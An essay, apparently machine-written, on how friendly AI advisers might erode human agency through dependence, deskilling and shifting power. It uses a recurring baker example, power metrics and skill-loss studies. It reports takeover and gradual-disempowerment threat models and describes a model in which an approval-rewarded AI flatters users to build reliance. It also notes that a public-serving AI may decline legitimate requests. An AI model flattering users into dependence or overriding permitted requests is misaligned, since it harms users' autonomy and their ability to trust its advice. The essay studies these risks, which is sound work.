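# Friendly AI and Human Agency: Dependence, Shifts of Power and Loss of Control over the Long Run

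## What a friendly AI is, and what its friendliness leaves open

A friendly AI tries to serve people's interests and has no hostile or hidden aims. Writers on the subject ask how living with such systems for decades would affect people, and above all whether people would keep their agency, meaning the capacity to form aims, choose among options and act on their choices. The worry about agency remains even if AI avoids the problems that most writing about its dangers starts from, which are malfunction, criminal misuse and machines with goals of their own.

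Suppose a thirty-five-year-old woman who runs a small bakery consults an AI adviser about loans, suppliers, insurance and her blood pressure. On yes-or-no choices she is right seven times in ten and the adviser nine times in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about a third of the choices, and the adviser will be right in roughly four out of five of those disagreements. She would be foolish to overrule it regularly, so she follows it. She does a little less of her own reading each year, and eventually she is right only six times in ten. The adviser is now right in six disagreements out of seven, so she has a stronger reason to defer than at the start. If she makes one choice a week, she will have made about a thousand by fifty-five, and her business and her health will probably be better because she followed the adviser.

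The effect of those twenty years on her is harder to judge. She may be unable to tell a bad recommendation from a good one, or to run the shop for a month if the service closed or tripled its price. She may now want some things because of how the adviser laid out her options. Nobody deceived her, and it is hard to point to a week when she went wrong.

The numbers are invented, but products of roughly this kind exist. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a December 2026 announcement, describes personal agents named dots that "find ways to help before you ask". A dot catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, or notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago has dropped in price and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request.

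### Three grades of friendliness

An AI agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to get something done. This definition follows the one that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives for agents of any kind. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, produces what people want. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at practically every kind of intellectual work. The baker's adviser does not have to be superintelligent, only better than she is.

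"What people want" leaves open which people and which wants, and "friendly" can mean at least three things. An instruction-following AI carries out its user's instructions as the user meant them. A user-serving AI pursues the user's interests, so it may question an instruction that would harm her. A public-serving AI gives weight to everyone its actions affect, including people who have never used it. Suppose the baker asks for a plan to undercut the shop across the street until it closes. The instruction-following AI draws up the plan. The user-serving AI might warn her that a price war would use up her savings, and help if she has enough to get through it. The public-serving AI would also consider the effects on the rival's family and on customers, who would soon have only one bakery to choose from.

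I doubt that anyone should read these grades as steps towards safety. The more people a system is meant to serve, the more its designers must rely on the system's own estimate of what is good for those people, and the more often it could act against an instruction. A public-serving AI might spare the rival shop, but it might also decline a request that its user had every right to make.

The grades matter because an argument against one may fail against another. A public-serving system could, in principle, notice and avoid harms that an instruction-following system produces as side effects. The objection that power over people is wrong even when used kindly can be isolated only at the public-serving grade, because at the other two there is usually some person with ordinary selfish aims to blame. The worry that people might be unable to take back what they have handed over applies at every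 grade.

Today's systems do not reliably reach even the first grade. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misreads what its user wanted. He is one commentator summarising early reactions, but his complaint is a reminder that people assume friendliness for the sake of argument and that it does not describe current products.

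### The contrast with takeover

*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an AI catastrophe in which the systems follow human directions throughout. In the more familiar story, a system develops aims at odds with people's, hides them, and uses its superior planning to take power. In this one, firms and politicians adopt AI systems because they work, and competitors copy the winners. Company boards can still vote against their AI's advice, but this eventually becomes very expensive, because the AI has the better strategy and the share price falls when a board rejects it.

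*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks by cause into misuse, where people do harm with AI; misalignment, where the system pursues something other than what people intended; and systemic risks, which arise from the way AI fits into an economy and a society. The loss of human abilities through reliance on machines is a systemic risk, and it can happen even if no individual system behaves badly. Grey and Segerie also warn that the categories overlap. A population that no longer understands its own infrastructure would presumably be easier for a hostile system to overpower.

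Developers can test a model for deception, so they might detect a takeover plot. They would find no such plot in the baker's case, because the change is in her and in the market around her. Better alignment is the main defence against takeover, but it could also hasten changes like the baker's, because people have better reason to hand things over to a trustworthy system.

80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely any of this is, and lists several reasons for doubt. One is that advanced AI, if it is safe in other respects, will help people handle the problem. I find this the most serious objection, and how far it succeeds depends on the grade of friendliness. A user-serving adviser could ask the baker for her own answer before showing its recommendation, so that she stays in practice. An instruction-following one would do so only if she told it to, and she may well prefer the adviser that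 saves her the trouble. People could also lose some influence without anything like a catastrophe following. And a society of happy people expertly managed by benevolent machines might, on some views, be a good outcome. Whether it would be depends on what agency is worth to people who are otherwise doing well, which evidence about skills or jobs cannot settle.

### A short history of the idea

The novelist Samuel Butler worried about human subservience to machines in the 1860s, and a century later the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said people might be lucky if the machines kept them as pets. The current form of the idea owes a lot to Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Most of that book is about control, the ability to direct a process and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. A machine that is certain of its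 objective has no reason to let anyone switch it off, but for an uncertain machine, an attempt to switch it off is evidence that it was about to do something unwanted, so it makes sense to defer. In his essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell describes the resulting behaviour as more robust, controllable and deferential.

Russell uses the word "enfeeblement" for what could go wrong after that proposal succeeds. Children who grow up without human company do not learn to speak, so much ordinary competence evidently comes from other people, and each generation has to make the effort to learn it again. If machines hold the knowledge and do the work, people have less reason to make that effort. The *You On AI Field Guide*, an unsigned online summary of Russell's thought, adds that his scheme assumes a human with purposes worth assisting and cannot supply those purposes itself.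 That seems right, and it is a gap in the scheme, because a machine that learns what the baker wants by watching her also changes her by helping her.

In 2025, research shifted its focus from individuals to institutions, chiefly through a paper on "gradual disempowerment" by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. By September of that year, Grey and Segerie had written a chapter for an AI safety textbook with sections on enfeeblement, mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

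General news outlets later covered the idea. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, from late 2026, reports researchers' fear that users will end up as mere "approvers" of what machines propose. It quotes Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks robotics, as saying that AI could take over "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". The article relies on an imaginary hammer factory and experts' opinions, so it is better evidence that the idea has spread than that it is true.

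Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports a November 2026 dispute over "Handoverism", the view that building superintelligence means handing power to it. Critics accused the AI company Anthropic of planning such a handover. Mowshowitz himself thought there was no plan, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the accusations at length.

### How much people already hand over

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025, according to company statements collected by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). It now has more than 1.2 billion, or about one in seven people worldwide. More than 100 million people pay for it, as Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports from an OpenAI briefing on 2 December. These are OpenAI's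 own figures. They measure how many people use ChatGPT but are a poor guide to how much people rely on it, since a weekly user may have asked only one question.

The topics people ask about are more informative. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said people first used it mostly for help with writing and code. Over the past year, he said, they have moved into looking up people, places and products, and asking about finance and health, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

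Besides answering users, dots act without a prompt. With the user's permission, a dot can sign in to her accounts on websites, and it can pay for purchases. Mediasat notes that the user confirms every payment, but this protects her only as long as she reads what she is confirming.

A second kind of measurement is the length of task a model can finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people on a large set of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 per cent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly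 every 3.6 months. Faisal takes these figures from the news site The Information.

The models did much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

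Records of actual work give lower numbers than METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The figures behind the averages range from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart overstate what AI can do in messy real work by a large and growing margin. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

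The sceptics seem to me to have the better evidence about present-day professional work. But OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and an AI adviser that would fail as an Epoch researcher may still be better than a baker at comparing insurance policies. It is already plausible that such an adviser would be right more often than the baker on questions with checkable answers, though for choices that depend on judgment this is still a forecast.

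### Five routes to lost agency

Dependence is reliance that has become hard to end, as when the baker can no longer do her own accounts, and an instruction-following system is enough to cause it. Such a system can also lead to delegation if it has a good track record. People then keep the right to decide but stop deciding, because approving a recommendation is quicker than thinking it through. Paternalism means overriding or narrowing a person's choices for her own good. It typically begins with user-serving systems, since a system must act on some view of her welfare before it can put that view ahead of her instructions. Influence can occur at any grade, because an adviser or companion that someone consults every day will change what she believes and wants, even if it is only trying to help. Lost leverage affects people collectively, when institutions stop needing their work, taxes, consent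 or custom and so have less reason to heed them. It can happen even while every AI faithfully serves its own user.

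## Agency, autonomy, control and power

Whether the baker has lost anything over her twenty years depends on whether we consider her agency, autonomy, control or power, because people can lose any one of these and keep most of the others. Control includes being able to step in when something goes wrong. A person has autonomy when she acts on beliefs and values that are her own, meaning that she would keep them if she understood how she came by them. Power is the range of outcomes a person or group can bring about.

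### Four hard cases

In a hypothetical country, automated firms earn the national income and a trust run by AI pays every citizen a generous share. The citizens travel, study, raise children and run their own households, choosing freely according to their own values. Nobody can change the trust's policy, because there is no vote on it and the firms need no workers who might strike. These people have agency, autonomy and control over their own affairs as individuals, but as a group they have almost no power over the country's direction. They do not bring about their own prosperity, because it would arrive whatever they did.

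A patient who needs a new heart valve reads about the risks, picks a surgeon and signs the consent form. For four hours under anaesthetic, she cannot form an aim or act on one, so she has no agency and no control over the operation. She keeps her autonomy because what happens to her follows from a decision she made based on her own values. If the operation succeeds, she will have more power.

A man discusses his business plan with a chatbot every evening. It calls the plan brilliant, and he quits his job and borrows against his house. He has formed an aim, chosen among options and acted, and he could have stopped at any point. But he has lost autonomy, because he would drop the belief he acted on if he saw that it came from flattery. A chatbot built to encourage people could do this without having a hidden aim.

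A planning official receives forty building permits a day, all drafted by an AI. The law lets him refuse any of them, and his signature decides whether each building goes up, so he has agency and a fair amount of power. But he has lost control because he cannot tell a sound draft from a faulty one. He doesn't know which permits to refuse, and refusing a few at random would improve nothing.

Political scientists have mostly studied power over other people, which is narrower than power as the range of outcomes a person can bring about. Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can change what the second does. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep options from being considered, and Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people want, which leaves them with no grievance to report. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment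 through an Advice Channel*, models the first two mathematically for a person and an AI adviser. In the model, Dahl's power is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and Bachrach and Baratz's is the reduction in what she can secure for herself. Oberman leaves Lukes's kind for later work, so his model covers the official better than the flattered man. The closest relative of the broader notion of power is Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well someone is doing by the set of lives she could actually choose.

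### Empowerment: how much a person's actions show in what follows

A numerical measure of power would help with cases like the baker's, where some abilities grow while others shrink. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), an early proposal from research on artificial creatures, looked for a single quantity that any organism would benefit from increasing. More sugar lets a bacterium reach more places, higher rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money gives a person more options. The paper proposed that all three increase the amount of influence an agent has over what it later perceives.

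Suppose a person freely picks a sequence of actions, and someone who sees only the outcome tries to work out what she did. The more the outcome gives away, the more her actions shaped it. Mutual information measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Empowerment is the most mutual information she could produce by any way of choosing her actions:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

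Here A stands for her actions, S for what she perceives afterwards, and p(a) for the probability that she picks each action. When each action always has the same effect, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes she can reach, so two outcomes give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. Unreliable actions count for less. A switch with two settings and two possible results provides about 0.53 bits if it produces the intended result nine times in ten, and 0 bits if it does so only half the time.

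Empowerment includes only influence that the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never senses any effect, this ability adds nothing to her empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues measure it. *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), by the same researchers, describes empowerment as the options "available and visible" to an organism. Oddly, this means that a donor who never learns what her money did gets no empowerment from giving it, even though her gift had an effect.

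People can also be wrong about how much influence they have. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. The flattered man's subjective empowerment may rise every evening while his objective empowerment stays the same.

A more serious problem is that the formula does not include goals. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) describe a case in which a person has four possible goals, seven switches that affect none of them, and three steps in which to act. One AI assistant lets the switches work but blocks all four goals. At each step the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment.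 Another assistant freezes the switches and makes every goal attainable. The person can then reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none, so there are 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. She therefore has far more empowerment with the first assistant, even though she can achieve none of her goals.

That example is deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 situations each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and there were no useless switches. They compared empowerment with goal revelation, which is how much an onlooker could learn about a person's goal from events. The same situation scored best on both measures only 57.8 per cent of the time. Goal revelation is also flawed, because if an interface mixed up its menu so that each request produced the wrong result, an onlooker could learn just as much about the person's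 goals, but she would never attain any of them.

### POWER: average success over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put goals into the definition. They wanted to know whether AI agents would tend to seek power, but their measure, which they write in capitals, works for anyone who moves between situations by choosing actions. They represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation. For each goal one computes the best total that a perfect chooser could collect from where she stands, counting later rewards for less, and then takes the average over many goals:

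POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [V\*(R, s) − R(s)]

V\* is the highest total reward the person can get starting from situation s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the person has no choice about it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front rescales the result to the size of a single reward.

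If every situation's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. Someone who can settle in either of two situations has a POWER of 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two such numbers. With n situations to settle in, POWER is n/(n + 1).

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a situation's POWER depends on the spread of goals that goes into the average. If reaching the dead end is the only goal, for example, the dead end has the highest POWER of all. To address this, they take any spread of goals and reassign the rewards among the situations in every possible way. If one situation offers a copy of all the options of another, plus others, it has at least as much POWER in at least half of these reshuffled spreads.

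That helps with an unknown agent, but less with a particular baker, whose goals are not a random draw. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds a similar limit in a more general setting. He sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that many choices cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the further inference that agents will pursue power because it is useful. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank. His objection matters for forecasts about AI agents, but POWER could still describe what someone is able to attain.

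POWER also assumes a perfect chooser. Turner and colleagues remark that some choice of lottery ticket would make a person rich, but that it would be strange to say the person has the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer a second version, which counts only the best plan a person knows about. That version suits the baker better, because the cheaper loan may exist whether or not she has an adviser, but she may lose the ability to find it over the years.

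### Guaranteed value: what a person can secure whatever the adviser says

Oberman rejects POWER because it requires assuming a distribution of goals and because it doesn't separate influence over outcomes from luck. Someone can score highly because good things happen to her whatever she does, so the citizens with the generous trust would look powerful.

He starts from a comparison that needs no assumption about goals. One situation gives at least as much power as another if it offers every future that the other offers. Many pairs remain unranked this way. A wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor one who can travel each have something the other lacks. To get a number, Oberman takes the goals of the person in question and asks how much value she can secure against any messages the adviser might send:

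guaranteed value = max over her plans of (min over the adviser's messages of the value she gets)

The person choosing a plan imagines which messages from the adviser would damage each plan most, then picks the plan that does best against its own worst messages. This doesn't require believing that the adviser would send them.

In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0. Left alone, she always does the hard one, so she is guaranteed 1 per round. Suppose she instead follows an adviser in 30 per cent of rounds. Her guarantee falls to 0.7, the average she would get if the adviser always recommended the easy task. A kind adviser would always recommend the hard task, so she would get 1 every round, but her guarantee would still be 0.7 because she would follow bad advice just as often.

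Even a small amount of compliance can matter a great deal when one choice affects the next. Oberman proves that the gap between what a person could attain alone and what she can guarantee is at most ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. With a horizon of about ten steps (γ = 0.9) and an ε of 5 per cent, she could lose at most 5 out of a possible 10. This is a worst case, and an ordinary adviser would cause a far smaller loss.

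In the model, a person can only obey advice or ignore it. Real people also learn from it. A driver who hears an unexpected instruction to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and take a third road. Such a person can guarantee at least as much as the one in the model, but Oberman leaves open whether her guarantee falls steadily as she relies more on the advice. He holds ε fixed when he computes the guarantee, although ε grows with use in the full model. He also holds the person's unaided skill fixed, although this was one of the things that changed for the baker.

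### An illustration: 8, 64 and 4 outcomes

In an invented example where the baker's skill does change, at thirty-five she can settle three matters by herself, such as which of two lenders to use. Each matter has two options, so she can choose among 8 outcomes. Twenty years later, with the AI's help, she can settle six such matters, which gives 64 outcomes. If the AI went away, she could settle only two of the original three, which gives 4.

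| | Outcomes | Empowerment | POWER, each outcome has a random value | POWER, only one of the 64 outcomes has value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, at thirty-five | 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| With the AI, at fifty-five | 64 | 6 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Without the AI, at fifty-five | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 | 0.06 |

The POWER columns use two distributions of goals. In the first, she assigns a random value between 0 and 1 to each of the 64 outcomes. In the second, one outcome, equally likely to be any of the 64, is worth 1 to her and the rest are worth 0.

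Her power with help has risen, but her guaranteed power, meaning what she can bring about whatever the AI does, has fallen. All the measures show this, because the 4 outcomes are among the 8 and the 8 are among the 64, but they differ in how much she has lost. Going from 8 outcomes to 4 reduces her unaided POWER by a tenth under one distribution of goals and by half under the other. Someone who would be content with any of several decent results has lost little, but someone who wants one particular result is now half as likely to be able to get it alone.

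The figure of 4 also assumes that she can ignore the AI completely. If some of her behaviour would still follow its messages, as in Oberman's model, she cannot be sure of even those four.

### Which of the two matters

On most days, the relevant measure is power with help. The baker has the adviser and uses it, so what she could do without it matters as little as how well she could bake without electricity. A crude calculation also favours using the AI. If the adviser has a one in four chance of being available when she needs it, her expected power is 6 × ¼ + 2 × ¾ = 3 bits, the same as at the start. If the chance is higher, she can expect more than 3 bits.

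That calculation wrongly treats bits as interchangeable. If the four outcomes she has left do not include keeping the shop open, the average does not help her in the month when the service fails. Such a month is likely to come. A service with a 1 per cent chance each month of closing or changing its terms has about a 91 per cent chance of doing so at least once in twenty years. This can happen even if the AI is friendly throughout, because friendliness does not protect against a bankruptcy, a change of owner or a long power cut.

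Guaranteed power also matters before anything fails. Whoever sets the price of the AI service can charge the baker up to the difference between running her shop with it and without it. That difference grew because the AI let her do more and she became able to do less without it. Failures are worse when they happen to everyone at once, because a baker who loses her adviser can't learn from a neighbour how to handle suppliers if he relied on the same adviser. Guaranteed power therefore deserves more weight for a whole society than for one person.

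Taken literally, though, the guarantee is a harsh standard. City dwellers could not feed themselves if every farmer stopped work, but few of them feel powerless because of this. They depend on many farmers, who compete with each other and are unlikely to stop together. Similarly, if the baker could switch to a second AI adviser that fails independently of the first, her guarantee against the first should include whatever she can do with the second. A second brand that runs on the same underlying model would not help her much.

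Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, go further and hold that another party's unchecked ability to interfere makes a person less free even if that party never uses it. Oberman cites Pettit as a reason for measuring the worst case. The practical argument rests on the chance that the help will stop or become more expensive, so it does not depend on Pettit's view of freedom.

### Deference that people can take back

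A defender of the AI could object that these measures count taking good advice as a loss. Guaranteed value falls when a person starts following an adviser, whether the adviser is kind and competent or bad. Yet the baker had good reason to follow hers. Deciding whom to trust is itself an exercise of agency, and often one of the best available, because nobody has time to become competent at everything or to check the engineering of every bridge they cross.

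The complaint is fair, because a fall in guaranteed power does not show that anyone has made a mistake. The patient who went under anaesthetic made none. Her deference would be worrying if she could not withdraw it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar argument about whole societies. They argue that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have effective decision rights, replacements they could turn to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In their view, disempowerment becomes permanent only if people lose those as well.

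The patient does well by this test because she can cancel until the anaesthetic takes effect, and the arrangement ends by itself four hours later. The official can formally withdraw his trust, but he sees nothing that would help him know when to do it. The citizens who live on the trust's payments cannot withdraw, even if they are content.

The ability to withdraw cannot be an absolute requirement, because people sometimes have good reason to bind themselves. A gambler who asks the casinos to bar him for a year wants an arrangement he cannot undo on a bad night. It seems enough that the arrangement comes up for review at some point when he is able to judge it, and that ending it then would not ruin him.

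The baker still has the right to cancel her subscription, but she would have to run the shop without the adviser for a month to find out whether she could cope. That would be a nuisance at thirty-six, but she might lose the business if she tried it at fifty-five.

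## Dependence: how reliance becomes costly to end, and what it does to skill

At thirty-six the baker relies on her adviser, meaning that she uses its output in place of her own judgment or work. At fifty-five she depends on it, meaning that stopping has become hard. This is partly because she has lost skill, but there are also practical reasons. Her adviser may hold twenty years of her accounts, and her flour supplier may accept orders only from AI agents.

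Compulsive use means continuing to use something despite having decided to stop. A diabetic depends on insulin but does not use it compulsively. A man who asks a chatbot to settle forty small worries a day and keeps failing to cut down uses it compulsively, even if he could manage without it after an uncomfortable week. A daily time limit might help him, but it would not restore the baker's ability to read a loan contract. Other people find a chatbot hard to give up because they have grown fond of it, which has more to do with influence than with skill.

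Everyone depends on things they would hate to lose, and this is often harmless. It matters more when dependence gives someone else power over them.

### Emerson's rule

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the classic account of dependence in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). His rule is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with B's stake (how much B cares about what A can provide) and falls with B's alternatives (how easily B could get it elsewhere). This is power over another person, as in Dahl's definition, and A has it even if A never uses it.

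Suppose the bakery earns 60,000 a year with the adviser. Without it, the baker could earn 50,000 at thirty-six but only 35,000 at fifty-five, so her dependence, measured in money, has grown from 10,000 to 25,000 a year. But if she could earn 58,000 with an independent rival adviser, she depends on her present supplier for only 2,000 a year at either age.

Electricity is a hard test for the rule. Households badly need it and have few alternatives to the grid, so the rule implies that the electricity company has great power over them. Yet the company doesn't tell them how to vote or what to cook. In many countries the law limits what it can charge and when it can cut someone off, so it has little chance to use its power. It also sells the same current to everyone and doesn't help decide how they use it.

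A family doctor is closer to an AI adviser, because patients act on her advice and often cannot judge whether it is right. They have a large stake in that advice. In most towns they could find another doctor, though a new one would not know their history. The doctor needs patients to earn a living, which gives them some power over her, and professional rules restrict what she may do. Most patients see her only a few times a year.

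Someone who uses an AI assistant every day has plenty of alternatives at first, since she can easily open an account with another company. But as she hands over more tasks, she has more to lose if the assistant becomes unavailable, and one of her alternatives, doing the work herself, gets worse as she stops practising. Relying on electricity doesn't erode skill in this way for most households, because they never knew how to generate it.

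Emerson's rule is about parties that want something from each other. A friendly AI may not want to exploit the baker's dependence, but the company that sets its price might, and so might a government that can give the company orders. Emerson also described how a weaker party can restore the balance. The baker could come to care less about the result, find other sources of help, join forces with other customers, or make herself more valuable to the supplier. If the service has millions of users, though, one bakery can do little to make itself more valuable.

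### How reliance builds up

Oberman models how a person could come to rely on an adviser gradually. As before, ε is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after each exchange:

next reliance = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the fraction of her existing reliance that fades each round, and η is the fraction of her remaining independence that the exchange turns into reliance. Suppose η is 0.05, δ is 0.01 and she starts with no reliance. Her reliance is 0.05 after one use and 0.097 after two, and it passes one half after about 15. Growth slows as she has less independence left to lose, and her reliance settles at η/(η + δ), about 0.83, where gains and losses balance. If the adviser then stopped adding to her reliance, ε, it would shrink by 1 per cent a round and take about 69 rounds to halve.

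Reliance builds up faster than it fades here because of the numbers chosen, which are invented. Oberman calls the recursion "deliberately a caricature". It is useful mainly because it separates the growth of a habit from its decay, so one can ask what affects each.

A system's training could affect η. Oberman considers a system that earns a reward for the approval its user gives each reply. It can give the most helpful answer, which in this part of the model builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful reply that does, perhaps because it flatters the user. The flattering reply costs c in approval at once. But people who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less and rate it higher, so each unit of reliance adds α to approval in every later round. If the system values each round at γ times the one before, the flattering reply begins to pay when γ rises above

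γ\* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

In Oberman's example, c is 0.1, α is 1, η is 0.01 and δ is 0, which gives a threshold for γ of about 0.909. The first flattering reply lowers the system's payoff by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.01 in every later round, so it takes at least ten rounds to make up the loss. At a γ of 0.95, the system gains by flattering the user until her reliance reaches about 47 per cent, after which it does better to give the most helpful answers. At a γ of 0.99, the switch comes at about 90 per cent.

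Such a system needs only a reward for approval and a long enough relationship with its user, not a hostile aim. A user-serving AI would not trade its user's interests for approval, so the threshold does not apply to it. But good advice can build reliance too. In Oberman's opening example, a driver stops checking his assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later he cannot reconstruct the route alone. The threshold calculation leaves out this path to reliance, although it is the more likely one for a friendly AI.

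### Skilled people who stop practising

Oberman's model does not cover deskilling, which means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work. Researchers can study deskilling through experiments and records of real work.

The best-known study of experienced workers concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for spotting growths in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months or so before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of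 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This comparison was not randomised, and other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and the doctors may have been busier. The centre that started with the highest detection rate, 39.7 per cent, also had the largest fall, as one would expect if its first figure was partly luck. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no record of how long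 doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how many growths they find.

Even if the effect is real, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They more likely looked less hard. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the image less when the software was on. Doctors might recover from a lapse of attention within days, but nobody has followed these doctors to find out. In a later reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed it to generate hypotheses.

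### People who are still learning

Randomised trials, which are easier to interpret, have mostly tested learners. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Some students had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a tutoring version that gave hints rather than answers, and the rest had no AI. Compared with students who had no AI, grades on the practice problems were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the tutoring version. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot got grades 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely removed this harm. The students took the exam soon after practising, so the trial cannot show how long the effect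 lasts.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test on 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers. None had used Trio, the set of tools for the programming language Python that they had to learn. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had the assistant for the tasks averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance.

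The widest gap was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them themselves, which was probably how they learned. People need the same skill to notice when an AI's code is wrong, so this kind of help could make them worse at supervising AI while increasing the need for supervision.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four participants let it write everything, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Seven asked only conceptual questions, took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, close to the average without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so better learners may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions. Still, as in the Turkish trial, the harm seems to come from receiving finished answers, and other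 kinds of help may avoid it.

### Giving up sooner

Skill also depends on whether people keep trying when a task is hard. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how AI assistance affects this persistence in three online experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some participants worked through a series of problems with a sidebar containing GPT-5, which had been given the solutions, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could attempt or skip.

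| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

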